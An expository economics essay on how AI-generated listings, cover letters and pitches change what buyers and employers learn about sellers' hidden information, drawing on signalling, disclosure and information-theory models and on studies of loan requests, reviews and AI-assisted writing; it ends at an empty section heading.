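# AI-written text in markets and the loss of sellers' private information

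## How text tells buyers what they cannot see

In most markets the seller knows something the buyer does not. The owner of a used car knows how often it fails to start, and a job applicant usually has a fair idea of how good they are at the job. Economists call this private information. Much of it can reach buyers only through writing, such as listings, reviews, proposals and cover letters, which a sender writes and a receiver reads before deciding whether to buy, book or hire. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that turns a short instruction into fluent prose, can now write any of these in seconds. Whether such text still conveys what the sender knows depends on how writing did so before AI, which economists had mostly worked out by the early 1980s.

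### The used-car problem

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, George Akerlof (1970) proposed an explanation for why a car loses so much of its value as soon as it leaves the showroom. An owner gradually learns whether the car is good or a "lemon" (American slang for a bad one), but a buyer cannot tell by looking at it. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars on offer. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality then falls, the price falls with it, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

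In the worst case, nothing sells because buyers cannot judge quality. To put Akerlof's example in dollars, suppose cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $10,000, only people who value their cars at less than that will sell, so the average car on offer is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, and nobody will pay $10,000 for it. If the price drops to $7,500, the average car on offer is worth $3,750 to its owner and $5,625 to a buyer, so again nobody buys. The same happens at every price, and no car is sold even though every one is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof therefore included in the cost of dishonest selling both the money that cheated buyers lose and the value of the honest trade that never takes place.

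"The Market for Lemons" lists guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences as institutions that reduce the problems caused by buyers' uncertainty about quality. A seller's own description of a used car is not on the list. The owner of a bad car can copy the description of a good one word for word, so a description helps buyers only if something prevents this copying or makes it unlikely.

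### Four ways writing can help

The simplest way text informs buyers is disclosure, where the seller states a fact that someone could check. For example, a car seller might write "112,000 miles, crack in the rear window." The buyer can look at the odometer and the window, and a seller who lied would face an angry customer with proof.

Writing can also work as a costly signal. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because an employer cannot see how productive a person is until well after hiring them. The employer can see what applicants have done, such as finishing a degree. Spence argued that such a signal separates applicants only if it costs the able less than it costs everyone else, counting time and mental strain as well as money. If it costs everyone the same, everyone facing the same wages makes the same choice and the employer learns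 nothing. Suppose an applicant for a bookkeeping job writes a page about the firm's published accounts. A competent bookkeeper does this in an hour, while an applicant who has bluffed about their skills needs a weekend and may still get it wrong. A sensible page is therefore some evidence of competence, whatever it argues. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, puts the same condition in terms of cheating, saying that a signal survives only if faking it costs more than sending it honestly.

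Many claims can't be checked and cost nothing to make. Economists call these cheap talk. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a doctor who announces that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can verify this, if only because "best" is undefined, and a bad doctor would happily say the same. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative, depending on how closely the two sides' interests agree. When they partly agree, the sender can convey a rough version of the truth, which gets rougher as their interests move apart. A hostel owner who describes the place as "lively" is believable, because a light sleeper who books by mistake will complain and leave a bad review. Buyers have no such reason to believe the same owner's claim that it is the best hostel in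 town.

Finally, writers reveal some things without meaning to. Someone selling a bicycle who mentions that "the gear thing sticks sometimes" discloses a fault on purpose, but also accidentally reveals that probably nobody with much mechanical knowledge has been looking after the bicycle. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, describe words, tone and sentence structure as evidence from which readers judge a writer's traits, such as diligence or deceitfulness. Such cues don't fit neatly into Spence's scheme. He used "signal" only for things an applicant can alter, and called fixed attributes, like age, "indices". A writer can alter a clumsy phrase only after noticing it, so a reader can treat an unnoticed one almost as an index.

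### Why silence counts as bad news

Disclosure differs from the other three in that, under the right conditions, sellers will volunteer even facts that make them look bad. Grossman (1981) proved one version of this, and Milgrom (1981) proved another in *Good News and Bad News*.

Grossman gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie. Suppose the seller puts no label on the box.

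1. A trusting buyer might guess that an unlabelled box is an average one, with about 50 apples, and offer a price to match.
2. A seller with 90 apples would refuse that price, because printing "at least 90" costs nothing and brings in more money. Full boxes therefore carry labels.
3. Buyers can work this out. An unlabelled box must come from the emptier part of the range, so they offer less for it.
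4. At the lower price a seller with 45 apples also does better by printing a label, then a seller with 20, and so on down.
5. The only seller with no reason to print anything is the one whose box is empty. Buyers therefore read a missing label as "no apples".

The same reasoning applies to vague labels. Buyers read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "seven". They assume the worst that the seller's statement allows, and a seller who foresees this tells them everything. This is nearly the reverse of Akerlof's account, in which owners of good cars leave the market because they cannot prove their cars are good. Here sellers can prove quality at no cost, and each in turn does so to avoid being grouped with worse ones.

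Grossman stressed that buyers can reason this way without any experience of the market. The apple buyer only has to ask why a seller with good news would withhold it. An employer who relies on Spence's kind of signal, by contrast, must have learned from past hires how education is related to productivity. If that relationship changes, the employer's beliefs will be out of date until new hires correct them.

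In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport it. The buyer then decides how much to buy. Milgrom showed that if the buyer takes account of whatever the salesman reports, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the decision. Milgrom also noticed another possible outcome, in which the buyer decides to ignore all reports, so the salesman makes only empty ones. He set it aside because it seemed unreasonable for a buyer to ignore even very precise information.

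The argument needs quite a lot to be true:

- Stating the fact costs next to nothing, and so does checking it after the sale, preferably in a way that a third party could confirm.
- Lying is impossible, or the penalty for it is heavy enough that nobody tries.
- The seller knows the fact, and the buyer knows that the seller knows.
- The buyer is sceptical, and notices when something is missing.

These conditions may not hold even for an ordinary used-phone listing. The seller may never have tested the battery, so silence about it could come from ignorance as easily as from concealment, and a buyer who assumes the worst will often be wrong. Milgrom acknowledged that his basic model assumes buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts out of many. The seller can then report only the most favourable ones,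 and the buyer cannot assume the worst about the rest in the same way, since the seller had to leave something out. Someone skimming thirty listings on a screen seems to be in a similar position to this buyer.

Grossman concluded that the lemons problem returns where checking costs too much. A used-car dealer can easily say that the previous owner drove carefully, but can't easily prove it. One solution is to make payment depend on an event that both sides can observe. For example, instead of explaining why past defeats were not their fault, a lawyer can offer to charge $1,000 for a lost case and $10,000 for a won one. This offer is also text, but the client can rely on it because of the money at stake, regardless of how well it is written.

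### What makes a text informative

The informativeness of a text is how much reading it improves the receiver's estimate of the hidden fact. Milgrom's framework makes this exact. He calls news "neutral" if it leaves beliefs where they were, whatever they were to begin with, and shows that this happens when the news is equally likely whatever the truth may be. For a phone whose battery is either good or bad, Bayes' rule gives:

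odds of a good battery after reading = odds before reading × (chance that the seller of a good one writes this ÷ chance that the seller of a bad one writes this)

Suppose half of all used phones have good batteries. Suppose 90% of people selling those phones write "battery is great", and so do 85% of people selling phones with bad batteries. A buyer who reads the phrase should raise their estimate of the chance that the battery is good from 50% to about 51%. Now suppose 4% of sellers with good batteries write "I usually charge it again around four", compared with 20% of sellers with bad ones. A buyer who reads that should lower the estimate from 50% to about 17%. The remark about charging, which a copywriter would cut, is far more informative than the praise.

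How well a text is written is separate from how much it informs buyers. Milgrom remarks that the form of a signal is in theory irrelevant to its ability to convey information, and a beautifully written listing that any seller could have posted gives buyers no reason to change their beliefs about the item. Sales do not measure informativeness either, because a text can raise sales by misleading people, and an informative text can make a sale less likely, as the remark about charging at four o'clock does. Good evidence on whether a text informs buyers therefore needs a measure of the hidden fact itself, separate from how readers reacted to the text.

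### What loan requests gave away

Lending provides such a measure, because borrowers either repay or they don't. *When Words Sweat* (Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein, 2019) examines 122,479 loan requests posted between April 2007 and October 2008 on Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. Each request came with a credit grade and other financial data, and borrowers could add text of their own. Lenders funded 19,446 of the requests, and about a third of those loans defaulted.

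The researchers trained statistical models on part of the funded loans and tested them on the rest. They scored each model by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repaid, so guessing scores 50%.

| What the model used | Score |
|---|---|
| Text only | 66.69% |
| Financial and demographic data only | 70.72% |
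| Both | 72.60% |

A few unverified paragraphs predicted default nearly as well as the credit grade, debts, interest rate and other data combined. Adding the text to those data brought a smaller gain of about two points. The gain was largest among borrowers with the worst credit grades, where the prediction score rose from 62.62% to 65.61%. In a rough calculation, Netzer and colleagues picked the 1,000 most promising loans with and without the text and assumed a $1,000 investment in each. The selection that used the text would have earned $57,571 more on the total investment of $1 million.

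The paper opens with two made-up requests for $2,000 to mend a roof. One borrower mentions a long marriage and two wonderful boys, asks God to bless the lender and promises to repay. The other says that the roof of their new home is leaking and that they pay their bills on time. The researchers estimate that the first borrower is about eight times as likely to default, other things being equal. In the real requests, the word "god" was twice as likely to appear when the borrower defaulted as when the borrower repaid, while "reinvest" was 4.8 times as likely to appear when the borrower repaid. The two groups also used different pronouns and verb tenses. Spelling mistakes had almost no association with repayment in one of the paper's regressions and only a slight one in another.

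Lenders picked up on some of the signs of default in borrowers' wording. Words associated with default also tended to be associated with rejection, but the correlation was only 0.354. "God bless" and "payday loan" predicted default more strongly than they deterred lenders, while phrases such as "explain why" made lenders warier than the repayment record justified.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one website around the time of a financial crisis, and repayment is known only for the 16% of requests that lenders chose to fund. The study's headline scores also combine facts that borrowers state about their finances, such as having a payday loan, with cues they probably don't notice giving, such as using the future tense. Still, the results are hard to explain unless unintended cues account for a meaningful part of them.

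Netzer and colleagues considered whether borrowers who heard of these findings might start to write like people who repay. They doubted it, because pronouns and tenses are largely unconscious habits and changing them takes a lot of mental effort. That was a reasonable view of people typing their own requests in 2008, but a borrower who asks a chatbot for the letter can now end up with different pronouns and tenses without any effort. The bookkeeper's page on the company accounts also takes little effort now, whether the writer is competent or bluffing. A buyer can still see the crack in the rear window, and a seller can still mention it, whether or not a machine drafts the listing. Which of these channels does AI writing affect: disclosure, costly signals, cheap talk or unintended cues?

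## What a writing assistant adds, drops and invents

AI writing can affect all four channels, and how much it affects each depends on what the seller gives the AI and what they do with the draft. Someone selling a five-year-old bicycle might know that the chain slips on hills, that a shop replaced the brakes in spring and that the bicycle has spent every winter outdoors. If they write the listing themselves, the buyer learns whichever of these facts they choose to include. Using an AI tool adds more steps where a fact can be left out, and some where a false one can be added.

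### From the seller's head to the page

A seller may supply only photos. *IPL* (2024) describes a tool that drafts a whole description from them on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace where individuals sell to one another. The system in *Bridging Modality Gaps in e-Commerce Products via Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) produces titles and attributes from images, for platforms where product data are often sparse. A photo of the bicycle shows the scratches on the frame, but not that the chain slips or when the brakes were replaced.

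The AI then fills the gaps. Language models produce text that is likely given what came before, so when a seller leaves out a detail, they tend to write whatever is usual for items of that kind. A five-year-old city bicycle becomes "well maintained" and "ideal for commuting". This may well be true, as it is of many such bicycles, but the tool would have written the same about another bicycle of that age and type.

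Finally, the seller can correct the draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this step with 81 people writing things like wedding vows and apology letters. Participants listed some details, received an AI draft that used them, and edited it to sound like themselves. They reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, for example by changing "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". This figure doesn't include the errors they missed. A seller also has less reason to correct a flattering error than someone writing wedding vows.

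Participants had more trouble restoring their own style. On a statistical measure of style, their edited drafts remained closer to AI text than to their unaided writing, yet they rated both the drafts and the unaided writing as equally typical of themselves. Unintended cues, such as the pronouns and tenses that helped predict default in the Prosper loan requests, may be lost because people can't restore habits of wording they don't know they have.

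### A ceiling on what the text can contain

Information theory limits what the AI's draft can tell a buyer. Let H be the hidden fact (say, whether the gears are worn), X what the seller gives the AI, and Y the text that comes out. If the AI has no other source of information about this particular bicycle, the three form a chain:

H → X → Y

The data processing inequality then holds:

I(H; Y) ≤ I(H; X)

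Here I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In words, the text can hold no more information about the gears than the input did.

A buyer who had the seller's photos and a copy of the AI tool could generate the same kind of listing, so the photos must be at least as informative as the listing. Most marketplaces already show buyers the photos. On those marketplaces, text made only from the photos adds nothing about the gears that a sufficiently expert and patient buyer couldn't have seen.

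The inequality concerns only facts that the AI cannot get elsewhere. A model may have learned in training that a certain brand's gears wear out quickly, and a buyer who didn't know this can benefit from reading it. But the fact applies to every bicycle of that brand, so it doesn't help the buyer choose between two of them. X also includes anything the seller adds while editing, as well as a repair history or the seller's old messages if the tool can read them.

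The inequality also sets only an upper limit, which a tool reaches if it keeps every relevant detail. The inequality does not compare the AI's text with what the seller would have written unaided. Someone who would have posted two lines may give a chatbot ten lines of notes, and the resulting listing can then be more informative than their own would have been.

Real readers can't extract everything a text contains. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. In classical information theory the message is highly informative because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode it, even though it is useless to everyone else. The paper therefore defines information relative to what a given class of readers can compute, and by this definition processing a text can increase its information.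 *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that such processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information. A buyer who wouldn't recognise a worn sprocket in a photo can learn about it from a caption, and a buyer who reads no Portuguese can learn from a translated listing.

### Three kinds of loss

An AI-written text can fail its reader in three ways:

- Omission: private facts never reach the page, or the wording smooths them over until they convey little.
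- Masking: differences in ability or effort between writers no longer show.
- Invention: the text contains particulars that are false.

Masking matters most for job applicants and freelancers, and its extent depends on whom the AI helps most. Omission and invention can affect any seller, including one who writes well and has nothing to hide.

Some of the clearest evidence of smoothing comes from essays. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Essays by people who had the chatbot write much of the text were 68.9% more likely to take no side than essays by people without access, and contained about half as many pronouns. Participants who used the chatbot only lightly, for example to look things up, wrote essays much like those of people without access.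 The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, so people with weak opinions may have relied on it more.

The same researchers avoided this problem in a second test, which used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. They gave three AI models the essays and an expert's feedback, then compared the AI revisions with the students' own. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models often changed the meaning. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. A grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps". All three models were small and cheap, and stronger models may edit more faithfully. But the example shows how a request for polish can remove a writer's doubt, which is often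 what a buyer most needs to know about. If an edit changes a seller's "I think the gears are fine" to "the gears are fine", the buyer can no longer see that the seller was unsure. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) makes a similar point about personal narratives, where hesitation and irregularity may themselves be evidence.

*A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E Commerce Text Listings from Images* (2025) compares two ways of writing listings from product photos. Going straight from image to text produced false statements at a rate of 12.7%. Predicting the item's attributes first, and then writing from those, cut the rate to 7.1% but made the text somewhat less fluent. When the direct system was wrong, it "generated a fluent lie", whereas the other system, when unsure, produced short and somewhat garbled text. A seller would be embarrassed to post the garbled text, but it is safer for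 the buyer, who can see that something is wrong.

### A bicycle with worn gears

Suppose half of all used bicycles have worn gears. Suppose also that owners who write their own listings mention the wear 80% of the time, while listings generated from photos mention it only 20% of the time, because wear seldom shows in a picture. If neither kind of listing mentions wear when the gears are sound, any mention means the gears are worn. But a listing that doesn't mention wear is stronger evidence of sound gears when the owner wrote it than when it was generated from photos.

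Out of 100 listings written by the owners, 50 are for bicycles with worn gears, and 40 of those mention the wear. Of the 60 listings that don't mention wear, 10 are for bicycles with worn gears, so the chance of wear is 1/6. Out of 100 listings generated from photos, 50 are also for bicycles with worn gears, but only 10 mention the wear. Of the 90 that don't, 40 are for bicycles with worn gears, so the chance is 4/9, only slightly below the 1/2 chance before reading the listing.

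The same figures give the mutual information. Before reading, the buyer's uncertainty is one bit. With owners' listings, a mention removes all of it, and no mention, which happens 60% of the time, leaves 0.65 bits. The average left over is 0.39 bits, so the text carries about 0.61 bits. With photo-generated listings, no mention happens 90% of the time and leaves 0.99 bits, so the text carries about 0.11 bits.

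The last column of the table shows the results if the photo tool also invents wear on 5% of the bicycles that have none.

| | Owner's own words | Generated from photos | Generated from photos, with false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of wear after a mention | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Chance of wear after silence | 1/6 | 4/9 | about 46% |
| Buyer guesses correctly | 90% | 60% | 57.5% |
| Information in the text | 0.61 bits | 0.11 bits | 0.04 bits |

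A few false reports remove more than half of the little information that was left, mainly because a mention no longer settles anything.

If new gears cost $90, a buyer who understands this should offer $15 less when an owner's listing doesn't mention the gears, and $40 less when a photo-generated listing doesn't mention them. The owner of a sound bicycle therefore loses $25 by using the tool, even though the tool wrote nothing false. A buyer who doesn't realise that a tool wrote the listing will deduct only $15 and, on average, pay too much.

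The tool improves other sellers' listings. A listing that would have said only "Bike, $80" would have given buyers no information about the gears, and the tool raises that to 0.11 bits. In this example, the tool helps buyers if the owner would have mentioned wear less than 20% of the time, and harms them otherwise.

Such sellers seem to be common. *IPL* explains that Xianyu built its tool because individual sellers often struggle to write a proper description. Of the sellers who used it, 72% published a listing based on the generated draft, and these listings had a quality score 5.6% higher than listings without AI help. However, the quality score doesn't measure how much buyers learn about an item's faults, and the sellers who used the tool may have differed from those who didn't.

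### Why sellers accept the default

Sellers could avoid most omissions by telling the AI more. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, set out a mathematical model of why people often don't. Each user has a preference about how the text should turn out, which the model represents as a point on a line. It might be the political leaning of a news article, for instance. Preferences follow a bell curve around the population average. The AI starts out with accurate knowledge of the whole curve but knows nothing about the individual user, and produces:

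output = w × what the user conveyed + (1 − w) × the population average

The weight w is close to 1 if the user has conveyed their preference precisely, and 0 if they have conveyed nothing. A user who gives no information therefore gets the average, which is the AI's default. The user's total loss is:

loss = expected squared gap between output and preference + λ × information conveyed

The information conveyed is again measured as mutual information, and λ is the time and effort each unit takes. A user can also spend a fixed amount of time and effort, Γ, to write without AI and get exactly what they want.

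Castro and colleagues prove that users divide into up to three groups. Those with common preferences accept the AI's default output. Those with more unusual preferences tell the AI what they want, in more detail the more unusual their preferences are. Those with the most unusual preferences write the text themselves, because explaining would take more effort than writing.

For example, when λ, Γ and the standard deviation of preferences all equal 1, about 61% of users accept the default, 24% inform the AI and 15% write alone. The users whose text ends up furthest from what they want are those just typical enough to accept the default. Their preferences are about 0.87 standard deviations from the average, so the default misses by that much. Someone 1.4 standard deviations from the average informs the AI and typically gets a text within about 0.64 of what they want.

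If everyone uses the AI, their texts vary less than their preferences do, and the higher λ is, the less the texts vary. The full variety returns as λ approaches zero, so better ways of instructing an AI would help. Training later models on these texts can reduce variety further. If everyone uses the AI and preferences lie within a limited range, every text eventually matches the default. This doesn't happen if people can choose to write without the AI, because those with unusual preferences then keep adding variety to the training data.

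The model concerns tastes, and applying it to hidden facts changes the incentives. Its users want the text to match their preferences and lose out themselves when it doesn't. When a listing gets a bicycle's condition wrong, the buyer may lose out instead. An owner whose gears are worn gains from a default that reads "good condition" and has no selfish reason to correct it. An owner who has just had the gears replaced would like to say so, but will bother only if the expected rise in price is worth the effort, which it may not be if the bicycle is only slightly better than average. This weakens the argument that sellers of ever emptier boxes of apples will each print a label, since that argument assumes that labelling takes almost no money or effort.

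A seller with something good to report, though, can type "new gears in May" into a chatbot with hardly more effort than into a listing. The effort that λ represents seems more likely to deter sellers from describing things that take longer to explain, such as how a bicycle handles. The model also assumes that the AI makes no mistakes, so it can explain why a listing leaves out facts but not why it includes invented ones.

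### How to measure informativeness

Mutual information is the most direct measure of what a text reveals, and rewriting that adds no information can't raise it. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) uses this property to build scores for text that can be manipulated only through errors in estimating mutual information. One of the paper's two measures uses total variation instead of bits. Total variation is half the sum of the gaps between how often each combination of fact and text occurs and how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. For the bicycles, it is 0.4 for owners' listings and 0.1 for photo-generated ones. In this example, those values equal the buyer's gains in correct guesses, from 50% to 90% and from 50% to 60%.

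Calculating either measure requires knowing how often each text occurs with each fact, which nobody knows for real listings. Researchers can instead train a program to predict a known outcome from the text, as Netzer and colleagues did with loan repayment. Success shows that the text contains information about the outcome, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better program might have succeeded.

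Similarity between texts is easier to measure because it doesn't require an outcome, but it doesn't show whether information has been lost. Suppose a thousand listings all read either "City bicycle, 21 gears, gears worn" or "City bicycle, 21 gears, gears sound". The listings are almost identical, but if they are honest, a buyer can learn from each one whether the gears are worn. Texts can also vary widely and be useless to the buyer, as a thousand different poems about cycling would be.

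Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, measured similarity and predictive power. They took 56,593 TripAdvisor hotel reviews from before 2013 and had an AI model produce two new versions of each. The model polished the guest's text for one version and wrote the other from only the guest's star ratings and basic details such as the hotel's name and the dates. They then trained recommendation programs to predict how many stars a guest would give a hotel, using earlier reviews by that guest and of that hotel.

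| Reviews available to the program | Average similarity between reviews | Typical prediction error, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.154 |
| Guests' own | 0.47 | 1.014 |
| Polished by AI | 0.51 | 1.029 |
| Generated from ratings and details | 0.57 | 1.052 |

Ziv and colleagues also tested the program they had trained on guests' own reviews on the generated ones. Its error was 1.011, about the same as on human text. The generated reviews therefore still contained the information the program needed, despite their similar wording, and the higher error in the table came from training on them. The result depends on the outcome being predicted. Reviews generated from star ratings can be good enough for predicting star ratings and still omit the broken lift, which the AI had no way of knowing about.

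*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives another measure, of how much of a text came from the person. It divides the information that the user's input shares with the AI's output by all the information in the output. The result falls steadily as the user supplies less, from a full text to polish, to a summary, to only a title. In two real chatbot conversations, it was 92.86% for an editing request and 16.14% for a piece of creative writing. This is useful for questions of authorship, but a seller who types "gears worn, chain slips" and gets back 300 words would score low even if both facts survive, while a seller who has the AI polish a page of lies would score high.

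Results also depend on who is reading and what they want to know. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, examined over six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had an AI model decide whether to select each listing, and measured how much usable information the text held about that decision. Listings created after ChatGPT's release held 0.143 bits more than earlier ones. Having an AI rephrase old listings without changing the facts added only 0.019 bits, so rephrasing alone doesn't explain the rise. In a survey of human readers, Frey and Ethayarajh found little or no change in how much the listings revealed about the readers' own choices. None of these figures measures how much a listing reveals about an item's condition, and a listing can make an AI agent's choice easy to predict while leaving out a defect.

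## How cheaper writing can hide or reveal ability

An employer who reads cover letters partly to see how well applicants can write them may learn less from a letter written with AI, even if every detail is accurate. Under Spence's condition, a good letter signals ability if writing it takes able applicants less effort than it takes others. AI reduces the effort for everyone, but that alone doesn't stop letters from working as signals.

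Suppose that being thought able is worth 10 units of effort to an applicant, and being thought less able is worth nothing. Each unit of letter quality takes an able applicant 1 unit of effort and a less able applicant 2. If employers treat a letter of quality 5 as proof of ability, a less able applicant would need 10 units of effort to gain 10, so there is no point in trying. An able applicant needs only 5 and comes out 5 ahead, so employers can use the letter to tell the two groups apart.

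Suppose AI cuts the costs to 0.2 and 0.3. A less able applicant can then write a letter of quality 5 for only 1.5, so employers have to require better letters. Letters separate the groups again above quality 33, where imitation costs 10. A letter that good costs an able applicant 6.7, compared with 5 before AI, even though each unit of quality now costs them a fifth as much.

This is because an able applicant's total cost depends on the ratio of their writing cost to a less able applicant's. AI raised that total from half of 10 to two-thirds of 10 by cutting writing costs 85% for less able applicants but only 80% for able ones. If it had cut both by 80%, the bar would have risen to 25 and an able applicant's total cost would have stayed at 5.

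There is a limit to how good a cover letter can be, though. If the best possible letter has quality 20, a less able applicant can match it at a cost of 6, which is worthwhile if employers would take the letter as proof of ability. No letter can therefore prove ability. If 80% of applicants are able, everyone writes the best possible letter, and employers learn nothing from the letters and value each applicant at the average, 8. This outcome is called pooling. If only half are able, a letter that everyone sent would be worth 5, less than the 6 it costs the less able. Two-thirds of the less able then imitate and the rest don't, so employers still learn a little from the letter.

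### Whom the AI helps most

Real pitches also depend on luck, and some people get much more out of a chatbot than others. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, build both into a model of applicants writing to employers and entrepreneurs writing to investors. The quality of a pitch, s, is:

s = a + e_n + G × e_g + ε

Here a is the sender's effort, e_n is their expertise and ε is luck. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't, and e_g is the boost AI gives this sender. Expertise and boost follow bell curves. The receiver knows whether AI is available but sees only the pitch, and pays the sender in proportion to the expertise they infer from it.

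Everyone in this model ends up making the same effort, because an extra point of quality earns everyone the same. Receivers expect this and subtract it, so the effort itself tells them nothing. They learn from pitches only because experts write better ones with the same effort. Their average squared error about a sender's expertise is:

average loss = (1 − ρ²) × σ_n²

The variance of expertise, σ_n², is the error receivers would make if they ignored pitches and assumed that everyone was average. The correlation between expertise and pitch quality is ρ. When AI is available:

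ρ² = (σ_n² + σ_ng)² ÷ [σ_n² × (σ_n² + 2σ_ng + σ_g² + σ_ε²)]

Here σ_g² is the variance of the boost and σ_ε² is the variance of luck. The important term is σ_ng, the covariance of expertise and boost. It is positive if experts gain more from AI than novices do and negative if they gain less. Without AI, σ_ng and σ_g² drop out of the formula.

Cowgill and colleagues prove that AI makes receivers less accurate whenever the covariance lies between a negative cutoff and a positive one, and more accurate when it lies outside them. To illustrate this, they set the variances of expertise and luck to 1 and the variance of the boost to 2. The formulas then give:

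| | Rise in pitch quality per unit of expertise | Variance of pitch quality | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| AI, covariance −1 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| AI, covariance −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.92 |
| AI, covariance 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| AI, covariance 0.62 | 1.62 | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| AI, covariance 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |

When the covariance is zero, AI helps experts and novices equally on average, but the loss in this model still rises from 0.50 to 0.75. It rises because the boost varies for reasons unrelated to expertise, such as patience or practice with chatbots, and receivers can't tell this variation from skill. If AI gave everyone exactly the same boost, receivers could subtract it and the loss would stay at 0.50.

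With these variances, AI improves accuracy only if the covariance between expertise and boost is above about 0.62, a correlation of 0.44. There is also a negative cutoff at −1.62, but the covariance can't go below −1.41. To pass a negative cutoff, AI would have to help novices so much more than experts that novices wrote better pitches. Receivers could then recognise experts by their worse pitches. Cowgill and colleagues consider this less likely in practice than a high positive covariance.

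### Similar pitches and hidden experts

People often worry that AI makes everyone's writing alike. In this model, pitches bunch together in quality only if:

σ_ng < −σ_g² ÷ 2

In the example, this means a covariance below −1. At −0.5, pitches vary more than they did without AI, but receivers learn much less from them. At −1, pitches vary exactly as much as before but contain no information about expertise, because each extra unit of expertise comes with one unit less of boost. An employer who checked only whether applications had become more similar would miss this loss of information. The model measures quality on a single scale, so it doesn't cover similarity in wording.

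Some senders lose much more than others, because receivers with less information keep their estimates closer to the average. Without AI, receivers would on average rate someone whose expertise is two standard deviations above the mean as one standard deviation above it. With AI and a covariance of zero, they would on average rate the same person only half a standard deviation above it. The expected squared error for this person roughly doubles, from 1.25 to 2.44. For someone of exactly average expertise, it falls from 0.25 to 0.19.

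In the model, AI can also reduce senders' effort. Senders work harder when receivers give pitch quality more weight, and in the example receivers always give it less weight once AI is available. At a covariance of 1, senders put in a third less effort, yet receivers learn more than they did without AI. The weight falls because pitches now vary so widely that an extra point of quality is less unusual.

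Cowgill and colleagues describe an informal demonstration by Cleo Abram, who makes popular science videos, that suggests experts gain more from AI. Abram, who has no art training, and a professional artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E, and 3,000 people rated them without knowing who had made which. AI improved both people's work, but the artist, who could ask for specific techniques and refer to art history, gained more. A bookkeeper might similarly gain by knowing which part of a company's accounts to ask a chatbot about and by noticing when its answer was wrong. But a chatbot can also give a bluffer competent-sounding sentences that a bookkeeper would have written without it. Which effect is larger probably differs between groups, since the covariance in the researchers' own experiments was slightly below zero overall but above zero for writers from non-English-speaking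 countries.

### A recommendation letter that stops working

Making letters easier to write can make them less useful even if they stay as informative as before. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives the example of a professor recommending a student who is equally likely to be strong or typical. Only the professor knows which. A weak letter takes no effort, while the effort of writing a strong one lowers the professor's payoff by 4. The professor gains 10 if the employer hires a strong student and 6 if the employer hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 2 from hiring a typical one.

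In one possible outcome, the employer ignores letters and the professor never writes a strong one. In another, the professor writes strong letters for every strong student and for half of the typical ones. A student with a strong letter is then strong two times out of three, so the employer breaks even on average by hiring one. The employer hires two-thirds of these students. A strong letter for a typical student is therefore worth 6 × 2/3 = 4, which equals its cost, so the professor has no reason to write more or fewer of them.

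If AI cuts the cost of a strong letter to 1 and the employer still hires two-thirds of the students who have one, the professor will write one for every student. To prevent this, the employer has to hire only one-sixth of the students with strong letters, so that the professor's expected gain from writing one, 6 × 1/6, equals its cost of 1.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a strong letter | 4 | 1 |
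| Chance that a student with a strong letter is strong | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance that the employer hires such a student | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Share of all students hired | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Professor's average payoff | 4/3 | 1/3 |

The strong letter is as informative as before. The employer does no worse, since it only ever broke even on hiring. The students and the professor are worse off, even though the AI was supposed to save the professor time. The professor would be better off promising not to use AI, but nobody could check whether they kept the promise.

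The result depends on the professor having only two letters to choose from, a restriction that works like the limit of 20 on letter quality in the first example. If the professor could write a more elaborate letter that cost just over 6, it would be worth writing only for strong students, and the employer could safely hire everyone who had one. With AI, that letter would have to be longer, but the professor could still write it. The result also requires the employer to choose exactly the hiring rate that keeps the professor honest half the time, although any other rate would suit the employer equally well and a real employer might instead stop reading letters.

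### Who sells the AI, and to whom

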